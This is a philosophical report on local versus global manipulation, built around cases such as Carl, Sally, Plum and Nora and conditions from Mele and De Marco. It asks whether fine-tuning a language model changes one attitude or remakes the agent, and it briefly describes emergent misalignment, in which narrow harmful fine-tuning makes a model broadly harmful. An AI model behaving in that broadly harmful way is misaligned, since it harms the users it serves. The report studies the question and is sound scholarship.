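# Local and global manipulation, and where partial fine-tuning of an AI model falls

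## What local and global manipulation mean

Philosophers who study moral responsibility distinguish two ways of tampering with a person's mind. Local manipulation implants a single desire or belief, while global manipulation replaces the whole set of values from which the person acts. Many philosophers think that global manipulation can excuse the victim for what she does next, but that an implanted urge she could easily have resisted does not. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because developers now routinely alter the behavior of finished systems. For example, a developer might train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on a few thousand additional examples so that it stops giving one sort of advice. This could be local manipulation, if it changes only one attitude, or global manipulation, if it remakes the agent.

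The question makes sense only if a language model is an agent with values, and it may not be. Any claim about a model's agency, its values, or whether an attitude is authentic (the agent's own) depends on that assumption. The philosophical cases avoid this difficulty because they are about humans.

### Responsibility and manipulation cases

To be morally responsible for an action is to deserve praise or blame for it. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, uses a simple account on which a person is blameworthy for an act if she performs it freely while knowing that it is morally wrong. Acting freely means exercising whatever control over one's conduct responsibility requires, and philosophers disagree about what that control is. The dispute concerns direct responsibility, which does not derive from responsibility for something earlier. A driver too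 drunk to notice the pedestrian he kills may still be to blame, but only because he is to blame for getting drunk, whereas victims of manipulation made no such earlier choice.

A manipulation case is a thought experiment in which someone alters an agent's mind without consent and the agent then acts on the result. Cyr's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* points out that "manipulation" is narrower here than in ordinary speech. It excludes lying to someone, playing on her emotions and threatening her, because these leave her character as it was. In Cyr's example, a professor wants Beth, a student with friends and hobbies, to do nothing but study. After failing to persuade her, the professor has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about school and less about everything else. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs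 the reasons on both sides, stays home, and offends her friends. The question is whether they are right to blame her.

Most cases of this kind belong to a dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* sets out the argument that a manipulated agent is not responsible for what he does, and that nothing relevant separates him from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, so nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. Compatibilists, who think that responsibility and determinism can coexist, have to reject one of the premises. Some accept that the victim is responsible. Others look for a relevant difference between the victim and the rest of us. That search makes the literature useful for judging an altered model, because it led philosophers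 to specify what a manipulator changes and by how much.

### Carl, Sally and Plum

*Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco 2022) uses the philosopher Alfred Mele's case of Carl as an example of moderate manipulation. Carl has committed himself to eating no snacks for six months. Every day he feels a few medium-strength desires to eat one, which he can always resist but occasionally doesn't. A manipulator then flashes subliminal snack messages at him, which produce one such desire about once a day. Carl gives in to these about 5% of the time, or roughly nine times over the six months. He still has his commitment, his other desires, and his ability to resist, and Mele finds it implausible that his responsibility for eating the snacks should depend on whether the desire came from his own appetite or from the messages.

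Mele's best-known case involves two people, Chuck and Sally. Chuck enjoys killing. When he was much younger he enjoyed torturing animals, though not wholeheartedly, and he freely set out to rid himself of his reservations. He succeeded, and he has now stalked and killed a homeless man named Don. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth, and she too shaped her own character. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* reproduces a fuller version of the case, in which she came to see herself as a teenager as self-centred, petty and somewhat cruel, and worked hard to change. Her character now leaves no room even for a desire to do anyone serious bodily harm.

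One night, while Sally sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values that compete with Chuck's and implants his, leaving her memory intact. She wakes wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she has always found unpleasant, and the desire surprises her. She thinks it over, judges correctly that it fits her values, and sees no good reason to refrain so long as she can get away with it. She makes a plan and kills him that afternoon. When she falls asleep again, the psychologists undo all their changes.

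When they kill, Sally and Chuck have similar values and may be equally able to reason about what they are doing. But many readers judge that Chuck is to blame and Sally is not. According to Cyr, Mele reports that most participants in some experiments with similar stories agree. Anyone who shares this judgement has to attribute the difference in blame to how Sally and Chuck acquired their values, because little else distinguishes them. Harry Frankfurt could not explain the difference this way, because he held that the origin of a person's motives is irrelevant to her responsibility.

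In Derk Pereboom's argument against compatibilism, neuroscientists can stimulate Professor Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to reason about his situation, they press a button that sets off a strongly egoistic process of reasoning, knowing it will lead him to decide to kill someone named White. Without the button, Plum's reasoning would not have been selfish enough to lead to that decision. In an earlier version of the case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, the manipulators cause every decision and action from moment to moment. One objection to such cases is that an agent whose thoughts have no influence on one another hardly counts as reasoning. In the button case, Plum does his own reasoning from start to finish. De Marco and Cyr add that his decision still issues from a process that responds to reasons and still accords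 with his higher-order attitudes (his attitudes towards his own desires).

### Where the line runs

McKenna distinguishes global from local manipulation by extent. In global manipulation, someone alters or fixes a large swath of the agent's psychological states. In local manipulation, the agent merely comes to have, say, one particular belief or desire. "A large swath" is vague, and Mele's notion of a value helps specify which states matter most. In his deliberately thin sense, a person values something when she has a positive motivation towards it and believes it to be good. She can value peanut butter in this sense, as McKenna remarks, as well as the welfare of her children. A value system is everything a person values in this sense, together with the relative strength of each value.

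Local manipulation, as in Carl's case, adds, removes or strengthens one or a few attitudes and leaves the rest of the agent's values in place. Global manipulation, as in Sally's case, replaces the agent's value system, or so much of it that the old values no longer guide action. Beth the student lies between them. The neuroscientists didn't erase her affection for her friends, and it still has some weight when she deliberates, but they changed the weight of nearly everything she cares about. Whether her case is global depends on whether her old values can still determine what she does.

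In the debate about determinism, "global manipulation" often has a broader meaning than this. Opponents of compatibilism use it for any pervasive control, including control that starts at birth, and argue that compatibilists cannot deny that agents controlled in this way are free. McKenna's phrase "alter or fix" allows for the broader meaning, and one of his illustrations is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community that conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. In a more extreme example from Mele, the goddess Diana creates a zygote knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who performs a certain act thirty years later. De Marco and Cyr call this original design, as opposed to the mid-life manipulation of Sally and Plum. McKenna thinks original design is simply manipulation at an earlier date, while Cyr denies that it is manipulation at all. This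 report uses the narrower sense, in which someone must replace values the agent already had, because the developer in the opening example starts from a finished model.

"Local" describes the size of a change, and doesn't clear the manipulator of blame or make the victim responsible. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, describes Larry, who lets a stage hypnotist treat his fear of clowns. The hypnotist instead implants a few psychological states that will make Larry rob a bank the next day. Larry endorses the desire when he acts on it and is open to reasons, yet Matheson thinks, as most readers probably will, that he is not to blame. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, gives a contrasting example. Phil believes on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fitting target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. Surgeons give him the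 opposite belief overnight. In the morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that many readers could be brought to feel that Phil is not responsible for the good deed.

Larry and Phil each receive a small implant, but Phil would have gone to the building site anyway, whereas Larry's robbery depends entirely on what the hypnotist implanted. Plum's case is like Larry's. The intervention on him is brief and there is no sign that it rewrites his values, so it is local in extent, yet it still settles what he does. Plum kills a man after one push, while Carl acts on only nine of about 180 induced urges. The extent of a change therefore doesn't always match how firmly an act follows from it, and a verdict about responsibility needs to consider both.

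Extreme global manipulation may replace the victim with someone else. McKenna assumes that the manipulators don't destroy the victim's identity, so the person who wakes up is the one who went to bed. But Matheson argues that if the psychologists gave their victim false memories to match her new values, a psychological theory of identity would count her as a different person. He relies on Derek Parfit's version, in which a person persists only through overlapping chains of strong connection, each preserving more than half of the psychological links that normally hold from one day to the next. The new person might then be responsible for the killing without the original person being responsible for it.

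### How a developer changes a language model

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. The computation depends on numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them or more. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of writing. At each point, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the fragment that actually came next and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text in almost any voice, but has no settled style of its own.

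Later training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample conversations that show the behavior they want. The model then produces answers, which people, other models or automatic checks score, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. By the end, the model has fairly stable habits across tasks, such as answering questions, declining some requests and keeping a certain tone. Researchers call such a pattern a persona if a short description of character captures it.

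Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, in the same way but on a smaller dataset. Some methods adjust all the weights, while others freeze them and train a small set of additional ones. In both cases the change is present in every later conversation, whatever the subject, so training on a narrow dataset can change behavior on other subjects. The weights that produce medical advice also produce financial advice, and training on narrow harmful data sometimes leads to broadly harmful behavior, which is called emergent misalignment.

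Activation steering does not change the model's weights. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, its activations, for every fragment of text it processes. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to some trait, for instance by subtracting the average activations over texts that do not display the trait from the average over texts that do. They then add a multiple of that direction while the model runs. A larger multiple gives a stronger effect, and when they stop adding it, the model is exactly as it was. A prompt is an even lighter intervention. It is part of the text the model reads, such as an instruction that the developer places before the user's question, and later text can include arguments against it.

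These techniques differ in how closely they resemble what philosophers call bypassing. De Marco describes it as acquiring or changing an attitude in a way that does not engage the agent's capacities to assess, endorse and revise her own values. A prompt is closest to telling a person something. Steering resembles Plum's button, or the older story of constant stimulation if the researchers leave it switched on. Fine-tuning resembles the night-time work on Sally, at least as a method, because the model does not weigh the change before it is made. But the method does not show how extensive the change is. De Marco also warns against treating bypassing as an excuse in itself, since many everyday influences on people quite possibly work the same way.

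### The steps of a judgement

To judge a particular fine-tune, we first have to choose a test, because theories of responsibility differ on what matters. Mele, who has developed his view into a formal condition, considers whether something suddenly and radically transformed a value system that the agent was responsible for having. For Frankfurt, only the agent's state at the time of action matters. Matheson considers whether the action stems from a coherent psychology. The same alteration could excuse an agent on one of these views and make no difference on another.

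The classification also depends on the baseline, the earlier state used to judge the alteration. On Sally's second night, the psychologists again replace her whole value system while she sleeps, without her consent. This is global manipulation relative to the woman who killed George, but a repair relative to the woman of two days before. Fine-tuning raises the same problem. If a developer trains away an assistant's habit of refusing certain requests, the assistant has lost something, but the pretrained model it came from had no such habit. It is also not obvious whether the earlier assistant training counts as original design or as a first round of mid-life manipulation.

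Once the baseline is fixed, we can measure the spread of a trained change, which is how strongly the change appears out-of-domain (outside the subject matter of the fine-tuning data) compared with in-domain. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about drug doses, and its refusal rate on those questions rises by 90 percentage points. If its refusal rate on cooking questions rises by 1 point, the spread is small. If that rate rises by 40 points, the spread is much larger, because the training has also changed how the model responds to unrelated questions.

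Whether the change counts as local depends on both the measured spread and the chosen test. A small spread favours calling it local, but under any test that excuses Larry and Plum, the developer would also need to know how firm the new habit is, and so how often the model departs from it when there is good reason to.

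## How much must change before responsibility is lost

Someone secretly interferes with both Carl and Sally, so philosophers who hold Carl responsible for his snacks but excuse Sally for killing George have to explain the difference. In the most developed explanations, a victim is excused only if the interference bypasses her control over her own mind and the change is big enough, or of the right kind, to affect what she can do.

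### Why bypassing is not enough

*Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco 2019) adopts Mele's account of the ordinary capacities that a manipulator bypasses. People use these capacities to weaken a desire that conflicts with their better judgement, calm an emotion they think misplaced, stop wishful thinking from shaping a belief, or examine a value and give it up. Someone who takes up running because her doctor persuades her has used some of them, but someone who wakes up wanting to run because a surgeon implanted the desire has not, even if she can think about the desire afterwards.

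De Marco discusses a test of responsibility that Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman proposed for patients whose character changes after deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends electric current into the brain. On their view, a competent person is fully responsible for acting on a trait only if she would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection on how she came to have it. They give the example of Jane, who devoted her life to relieving poverty until a neurosurgeon secretly turned her into a miser. If learning the truth would set Jane against her miserliness, she is not fully responsible for acting on it.

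De Marco's counterexample is Sadie, whose surgeon makes the same change and also weakens, without removing, her aversion to acquiring desires in this way. Sadie could still reject her miserliness but wouldn't, even if she resented the surgery, so she passes the test. Yet it is hard to believe that the extra tampering makes her more responsible than Jane. De Marco concludes that a theory must also consider the values Sadie held just before the operation, because they had no influence on the result.

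Bypassing can explain a loss of responsibility even when there is no manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm changes her overnight in much the same way. If we excuse Natalie for killing her neighbour, our reason can't be the presence of a manipulator, which some rival theories rely on.

Bypassing a person's capacity to assess her own values doesn't by itself excuse what she does, because very slight everyday influences can bypass it too. De Marco quotes several that McKenna compares with a mild manipulation: a lapse of attention caused by bad digestion, a quick spike in blood sugar, and an unexpected remark about one's abusive father. Any of these could tip a decision, and some advertising may work in the same way. If acting on an attitude acquired through bypassing always excused people, they would be responsible for much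 less than we normally suppose. Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, makes a related point about interference with the brain. If neuroscientists removed a few of a woman's childhood memories and she then sent someone a rude email, it isn't clear why the surgery should excuse the email.

A large change is not enough to remove responsibility either. De Marco notes that someone who arranges her own transformation may well be responsible for some of what she does as a result, however different she has become.

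### Mele's condition

Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents* contains the most precise attempt to combine these points. His condition, which Mele restates in his 2025 paper, specifies when an agent does not act freely and is not directly responsible for an act. All four of these clauses must be true:

1. For years before the change, the agent's value system left no room even for a desire to do something of that kind, let alone an intention.
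2. He was responsible for having that long-standing value system.
3. Very recently, and without his consent or any responsibility on his part, manipulation suddenly and radically transformed his value system, so that the act now attracts him.
4. Because of the transformation, either he can still do otherwise but only thanks to newly implanted values that are radically unlike the ones he lost, or his new values leave him with at least a "Luther-style" inability to do otherwise.

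The last phrase refers to Martin Luther's reputed words, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Daniel Dennett, whose reading Mele follows, thought Luther's reason was working perfectly, and that he could not do otherwise because he saw his situation so clearly. In this sense, most people could not torture a cat for ten dollars. Nothing restrains them, but they would refuse in any similar situation.

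Sally clearly meets the first three clauses, and she also meets the fourth. She could perhaps still have let George live, for example if she had expected the police to catch her, but only implanted values would have supported that decision, because her old competing values were gone. Carl's value system, by contrast, stays as it was, and his old commitment still helps him resist most of the urges.

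Mele also intends the condition to cover natural causes, so it applies to Natalie as well as Sally. It removes credit as well as blame. If the psychologists gave Chuck Sally's kindness and he spent the next day doing charitable deeds he could never have contemplated before, he would also meet the four clauses. De Marco and Cyr say many people will judge that he deserves no praise.

Meeting all four clauses of the condition is enough to remove responsibility, but an agent who fails one may still lack responsibility for some other reason. In Mele's example, manipulators work overnight to replace the values of Mike, a little rascal, with those of Mickey, a very nice boy. The next morning Mike is kind to a playmate. He is too young to have a long-standing value system or to be responsible for one, so he doesn't meet all four clauses. Mele is still strongly disinclined to give him credit, because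 implanted values produced the kind act, they were very different from the ones he had lost, and he would have had no chance of acting kindly without them.

McKenna has objected that how very young children acquire their values cannot matter to the first acts for which they are responsible, since their starting values are a matter of luck either way. Mele replies with the reverse case, in which manipulators give Mickey the rascal's values and he gleefully does something unkind the next morning. It would seem unfair to blame Mickey, even though he was never responsible for his earlier niceness. This is a good reply, and it suggests that the clause about responsibility for the old values is stricter than it has to be. According to De Marco, Mele says elsewhere that meeting the other three clauses would be enough to remove responsibility. This matters for language models because it is doubtful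 that a model could be responsible for the values it had before a fine-tune.

The requirement that the old values exclude even a desire is also strict. Suppose Sally has a sister who occasionally daydreams about hurting George but would never do it. If the psychologists gave her Chuck's values too, the daydreams would put her outside the condition, yet few people would think they make her responsible for murder. Larry, who robs a bank after hypnosis, and Plum, whose reasoning turns egoistic at the push of a button, also fall outside it, since nobody has radically transformed their value systems. Anyone who excuses them needs a further reason. De Marco explains that Mele wanted to capture only clear cases, because his main aim was to show that an agent's history matters at all.

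Mele's condition also applies to one kind of act at a time. Suppose that Sally is rude to a waiter on the way to George's house. Her old character was kind but may have allowed an occasional wish to be rude, in which case the condition applies to the killing but not to the rudeness. De Marco reads the condition as requiring a change that is radical "at least with respect to this sphere of her life". On this reading, a change that leaves most of a person's life untouched could still excuse what she does within one sphere. Likewise, a fine-tune that affects a single subject could excuse what the model does within that subject.

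### An agent with ten values

An invented case shows what the condition does and doesn't count. Nora, the treasurer of a charity, has ten values. Five of them oppose stealing: honesty, concern for the families the charity supports, loyalty to her fellow trustees, respect for the law, and a wish to deserve people's trust. The other five are gardening, chess, singing, cooking and long walks. She formed all ten herself over many years, and together they ruled out any wish to steal. Then a surgeon replaces some of her values, without her consent, with values that favour getting rich by any means. The next day she steals the charity's money.

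| What the surgeon replaces | Old values left that oppose stealing | Does Mele's condition excuse the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Five | No |
| Honesty | Four | No |
| All five pastimes | Five | No |
| All five values that oppose stealing | None | Yes |
| Everything except honesty | One | No, if honesty still enables her to refrain |
| Everything except gardening | None | Yes |

Losing five values can therefore excuse Nora when losing nine does not. Her responsibility depends on whether any surviving old value still supports leaving the money alone. The number of replacements matters only because each one makes it less likely that such a value survives. If the surgeon chose which values to replace at random, the chance of removing every value opposed to stealing would be zero after one replacement, 1 in 252 after five, about 8% after seven, and 50% after nine.

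The surviving value must also be strong enough to affect Nora's decisions. If the nine new values are so powerful that she would take the money in any similar situation, she has a Luther-style inability, and the condition excuses her even though she is still honest in other matters. The surgeon could do the same without erasing anything, by weakening her honesty until it no longer influences her decisions.

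Miller's *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History* describes a case with the same structure. Jason is a caring young man who has devoted his life to charity. Overnight, neuroscientists give him a new set of values and erase only the old ones that conflict with it. He now believes the world would be better without the "weaklings" he used to help, though he may well still love french fries and film. Miller argues that, shortly after the intervention, Jason is not to blame for his new contempt. His surviving tastes make no difference, because none of them gives him a reason to care about people in need.

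But a harmless taste could give someone a reason to refrain by accident. Suppose Nora can only take the money on the evening of choir practice, and her love of singing is the only old value she has left. That value contributes to her ability to refrain, so on a literal reading she no longer meets the fourth clause. Mele is not committed to calling her responsible, since his condition is sufficient but not necessary for lacking responsibility. Still, it would be strange if the choir's timetable made any difference. A natural repair is to count only old values that give her a reason to refrain because of the kind of act it is.

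### Values a person cannot shed

In earlier work Mele relied instead on the idea of an unsheddable value, which he roughly defines as one the agent can neither eradicate nor significantly weaken over some period. Miller gives the fuller version from Mele's 1995 book, in which the agent's psychology prevents her from voluntarily bringing about the conditions under which she would lose the value, and those conditions will not arise independently of her. Jason's neuroscientists make his new values unsheddable for a year. He can examine each of them only in light of the others, and they all depend on his conviction about the weak, which is too strong for any competing reason to dislodge.

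According to McKenna, the earlier view is roughly that an agent does not act freely if her act comes in a certain way from attitudes, such as unsheddable values, that she acquired through coercion that bypassed her ability to assess them. One difficulty is that unsheddable values are normal. McKenna, for example, could not stop caring about his wife's welfare at will. Miller imagines a woman, Kate, who thinks it so important to help people in need that no amount of reflection would change her mind, and this is to her credit. Another difficulty is that a person who cannot lose a value may still be able to act against it.

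Mele and McKenna misunderstood each other about whether a manipulated agent could still do otherwise. In Mele's original case, Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Brainwashers hired by the dean give Ann's values to a colleague, also called Beth, who had thought many things more important than philosophy. McKenna assumed that the altered Beth could still do otherwise, even though she couldn't shed her new devotion to work. Mele had meant that she couldn't do otherwise. According to Cyr, Mele accepts part of the blame for the confusion, which is one reason it matters that his updated conditions leave out unsheddable values.

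The 2019 condition avoids the problem because it depends directly on what the agent can do. Suppose that the old Beth could never even have wanted to miss her sister's wedding for an article, and that the new Beth misses it. If her new values make it impossible for her to go, in Luther's sense, she is not responsible. The same is true if she could go, but only because of something the brainwashers implanted. If her old love for her sister survives and could still have led her to go, the condition doesn't excuse her. The verdict no longer depends on whether she could shed her devotion to philosophy.

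The ability to shed new attitudes still matters in other ways. Mele imagines Mabel, who can immediately undo any change that manipulators make to her mind, and who would plausibly be responsible for her actions whatever they had done to her. Ordinary people need longer to undo such changes, which helps explain why Mele's condition covers only very recent ones. De Marco holds that even after a radical change, an agent can become responsible again once she has had a proper opportunity to shed the new attitudes, learn to resist them, or integrate them into her values.

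His 2019 paper adds that the more complete a change is, the harder it may be to recover responsibility afterward. Sadie could become as responsible as any other miser if she assessed her miserliness using attitudes she held before the surgery and came to accept it. Jason has hardly any relevant attitudes left. When he reflects on his contempt for the weak, he uses values that the neuroscientists chose to support it, so a year of sincere reflection might do little to make the contempt his own. On this account, surviving old values can enable an agent to refuse at the time, and can later give her a basis for accepting or rejecting what someone did to her.

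### Authentic evaluative schemes

Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers focus on a person's evaluative scheme, the whole framework within which she makes judgements. It consists roughly of the standards by which she assesses reasons, her long-term goals, the principles she uses in deliberation, and her motivation to act on all of these. She is responsible only if this scheme is authentic, that is, her own. Mele notes that their account, unlike his, explains how children develop into responsible agents, with an initial childhood stage and a later stage of full development. Nobody chooses her first scheme, and parents instil much of it before the child can assess anything. Haji and Cuypers hold that it can still be authentic so long as the upbringing doesn't undermine the child's later responsibility. Once she is fully developed, her scheme stays authentic only if changes to it come about through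 her own capacities for control.

This theory agrees with Mele's about Sally, whose authentic scheme the psychologists replace. It plausibly also agrees about Carl, since one more urge to eat a snack hardly alters the standards by which he judges his reasons. But it may be much stricter about small changes to the scheme itself. When the surgeon replaces only Nora's honesty, Mele's condition does not excuse the theft, because she still has four old values that count against it. Haji and Cuypers might well excuse the theft if it came from the implanted value. De Marco suspects that only their bypassing theory could commit its defenders to excusing anyone who acts on an attitude acquired through bypassing, and says it may therefore be too demanding. If everyday influences sometimes shift people's standards a little without their noticing, the theory would excuse much ordinary conduct.

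Matheson's more basic objection is that the "no bypassing" condition is ad hoc. Haji and Cuypers defended the condition by arguing that everyone needs it, both compatibilists and those who think that free will exists but requires determinism to be false. Matheson replies that philosophers who think moral responsibility is impossible have no use for it. He concludes that its only motivation is to give everybody else the verdicts they want. This would also count against Mele. But De Marco's account supplies some independent motivation. In cases like Sadie's, the person's own values did not shape who she became. The same explanation extends to people whose character changes because of a brain tumour or a head injury, and those cases arise outside the debate about determinism.

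### Between mild and radical change

Carl and Sally are extreme cases, and most alterations fall somewhere between them. De Marco examines the cases in between with a variation on Plum's story, in which a machine that no one controls sends out random radio signals that affect Plum's mind before he kills White. In the strong version, the signals do to Plum roughly what the psychologists did to Sally, and he is not responsible. In the weak version, they only prompt him to think about his situation in a certain way, as a friend's provoking words might, and he is as responsible as anyone else.

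De Marco then lists ways in which the signals could fall between these extremes. They could change more or fewer attitudes, and change them more or less strongly. The altered attitudes could be more or less central to Plum's values. Plum could have more or less opportunity to evaluate them before he acts, and more or less capacity to do something else. De Marco proposes that responsibility can decrease by degrees as the change becomes more severe, so an agent in the middle may be responsible for the killing, but less so than an ordinary killer. He leaves open that, strictly, blameworthiness might be what comes in degrees, rather than responsibility.

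The proposal is plausible but sets no threshold. De Marco gives no weights for the different features and accepts that our judgements about the middle cases will be messy. Nora's case shows how the features can conflict. Replacing her five pastimes changes more attitudes than replacing her honesty, yet honesty is more central to whether she steals. A rule such as "responsibility is lost when half the values change" would wrongly excuse people when many values unrelated to the act had changed, and wrongly blame them when only a few central ones had.

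The spectrum is more useful for comparisons. If one change is at least as severe as another in every respect, the agent should be no more responsible after it. Nora is no more responsible if she loses both honesty and respect for the law than if she loses honesty alone. When one change alters more values and another alters more central ones, this comparison gives no answer, and it seems best to consider how easily the agent could still refrain and whether her old values would help her do so. Montminy and Tinney, as reported by De Marco and Cyr, offer a way to measure how easily an agent could refrain. They argue that Plum is less blameworthy when the neuroscientists press their button because it is then harder for him to do the right thing. Of the nearby possible situations in which he could kill someone for personal gain, he refrains in only a relatively small proportion, while Carl refrains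 in about 95%. This measure does not establish what rate would be low enough to excuse someone, and it ignores whether the agent refrains because of an old value or an implanted one.

A threshold would also have to account for repeated changes. Suppose that the surgeon visits Nora on ten successive nights and replaces one value each time. No single change looks radical, but by the last morning none of her old values is left. De Marco considers a similar case, in which weak signals influence Plum throughout his life. If he can easily resist each one and controls what he does, he may well be responsible, because his life would be much like that of someone exposed to years of advertising. But if many signals arrive in quick succession, and he has no chance to shed the new attitudes, resist them or integrate them, their combined effect places him further along the spectrum. Plum can also lack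 responsibility after a slight push if he was radically changed the night before. A developer who fine-tunes a model several times would therefore have to compare the result with the model before the first change, not only with the previous version.

More effective manipulation also tends to leave its target less responsible. De Marco has studied neurocorrectives, brain interventions that a state might impose on offenders to stop them reoffending, and concludes that, other things equal, the better such an intervention works, the more likely it is to impair the offender's free action. Carl is a mild case. He remains responsible largely because the messages usually fail, and someone who needed him to eat the snacks would have to use a method that left him less able to refuse.

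## Views on which the size of the change does not decide

Mele and De Marco think that Sally isn't to blame for killing George, because the psychologists replaced the values that would have stopped her. Other philosophers judge her case, and Carl's, without asking how much either of them changed. Some consider only the mind a person has when she acts. Others consider who changed her and for what purpose, or whether someone interfered while she was making her decision. Pereboom thinks that even a manipulator is inessential.

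### The mind at the time of action

Frankfurt holds that a person is responsible for what she does if she wants to act on the desire that moves her. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, describes Frankfurt's example of a drug addict who would take the drug whatever he thought about it, but who approves of his craving. He may still be to blame, because his approval makes the craving his own, whereas an addict who gives in to a craving she hates may not be. The test does not depend on the past. Sally passes it because she examines her new desire, finds that it fits her values and acts on it.

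Frankfurt did place one limit on how a free person can be manipulated. In a 1975 passage quoted in Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011), he imagines a devil or neurologist who controls someone's mind. If the manipulator keeps intervening, his subject isn't free. If he gives her a stable character and then mostly leaves it alone, she may be both free and responsible. Because the limit depends on how often he intervenes, replacing her whole character in one night could leave her responsible, while a stream of small adjustments would not.

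John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza object that a brainwasher could implant the approval along with the desire. If approving of a desire makes it mine, something must also make the approval mine, and adding another layer of approval raises the same question again. Talbert reports that Frankfurt has not conceded, but Talbert himself defends the conclusion in a way that avoids the regress. He argues that blame is a response to the ill will or contempt that people show us when they decide what counts as a reason, and that we can judge this without knowing how they came to weigh reasons as they do.

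Talbert applies this to Beth, the philosopher whom brainwashers made as devoted to work as Ann. Suppose Beth injures Ann to delay Ann's research. If Beth is not to blame, Ann has to regard the injury as she would an accident or an animal's attack, even though a calm and reflective person hurt her on purpose. Talbert also finds it implausible that Beth could go ten years without deserving praise or blame for anything. But it is hard to see what time would add, since Beth would always be using implanted values to review her implanted values.

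The injury is the weaker of these examples, because Ann could recognise that Beth meant to hurt her and still direct her resentment at the dean who hired the brainwashers. The example of the ten years is more troublesome, because recovering responsibility in the way De Marco describes is hardest after a complete change.

Talbert's remaining argument concerns Chuck, who worked to make himself a wholehearted killer. Only someone who already found that life attractive would have tried, and Chuck didn't choose to find it attractive. If he can be responsible despite a starting point he never chose, perhaps Sally can too. This is a good argument against anyone who requires people to have shaped their own values. It is less effective against Mele. As Björnsson points out in *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, Mele only rules out certain histories and allows that someone who came into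 the world fully formed might be responsible.

On Talbert's view, implanting a single desire can excuse someone when replacing all her values would not. If the implant leaves her sense of what counts as a reason alone, Talbert doubts that she would do anything she was previously disinclined to do. If the desire is strong enough to overwhelm her, it is merely an urge. Talbert borrows an example from Warren Quinn, who imagines being disposed to turn on every radio he sees without wanting to hear anything. Acting on such an urge reveals nothing about a person's attitude to others, so the urge can excuse her. Larry would presumably still be to blame, because he endorses the desire his hypnotist gave him to rob a bank.

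Björnsson takes a middle position. He thinks a person is to blame for something bad if it happened, in a normal way, because her will fell short of what morality could demand of her. His example is Billy, a good father to children aged two, four and five. Manipulators replace Billy's competing values with selfish ones overnight, and in the morning he goes golfing and leaves the children alone all day. He could have stayed, but only because of something in the implanted values.

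Mele would excuse Billy completely. Björnsson thinks Billy is less to blame than an ordinary neglectful father, for two reasons. Billy's new values may limit how well he can respond to his children's needs, and so how much we can demand of him. His neglect also doesn't result from many earlier failures, as an ordinary selfish father's usually does. But Billy was able to stay at home, so he is still partly to blame.

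Björnsson also tries to explain why many people feel that none remains. If lightning burns a house down, most of us would say that the lightning caused the fire, while a fire engineer might blame the missing lightning rod. Similarly, the overnight change is so remarkable that it seems to explain what Billy did, and his selfishness begins to look like only an intermediate step. When we concentrate on the selfishness, he seems blameworthy again. Mele surveyed people on whether an agent like Billy was morally responsible, and their average agreement was a little over 3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). We would expect this if many people are torn, as Björnsson is, but the average could be the same if some people confidently blamed the agent and others confidently excused him.

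### The manipulator's purpose

Other philosophers think that a victim loses some or all of her responsibility because she is carrying out somebody else's plan. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) compares several versions of this view. Gideon Yaffe holds that a manipulator leaves his victim fewer possible lives than bad luck would, because he would correct her if she strayed from his plan. Robyn Repko Waller argues that someone deserves less praise or blame for an act if another agent effectively intends her to do it and intervenes to bring it about, unless she arranged this herself.

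Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for an act's causal source, the earlier factor that most dependably predicts the act as circumstances vary. Suppose the goddess Diana designed Ernie to perform a certain act. If his sister had texted him just before he acted, he would have been distracted and might not have done what he had decided to do. Diana would have foreseen the message and designed him differently so that he still performed the act. The source is therefore her decision rather than his.

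Ernie's case is the best reason to hold a view of this kind. Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass, so theories based on bypassing give no grounds for excusing him, though many people feel that he isn't fully responsible.

A tiny implant can also matter on these views. Waller's conditions apply to Carl, so he would deserve less blame for a snack after a subliminal message than after an ordinary urge. They seem to apply even if a friend successfully suggests a chocolate bar. Waller points out that the reduction in blame may be very small, and that Diana's plan affects Ernie much more deeply because it dictates everything he does. De Marco and Cyr reply that Diana might care about only one of his acts, and that Waller's conditions would still not distinguish a slight reduction from a large one.

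Natalie, whom a storm turned into a killer overnight, is a harder case for these views. Nobody planned the change, so these views don't excuse her. Supporters often accept this, but it means that if two equally kind women underwent the same change in their sleep, one by chance and one by someone's design, only the first would be fully responsible for the murder she then committed.

De Marco and Cyr add cases in which the manipulators exist but their plans go wrong. In one, the psychologists have the wrong address and operate on Sally instead of their intended victim. In another, Sally kills George as planned but also kills Henry, a witness the psychologists never thought about. In a third, an inexperienced manipulator turns a kind woman, Nelida, into a killer by luck, while most of his other subjects die and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. Sally and Nelida seem no more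 to blame in these cases than Sally is in the original, but most manipulator-focused theories have trouble excusing them in at least one.

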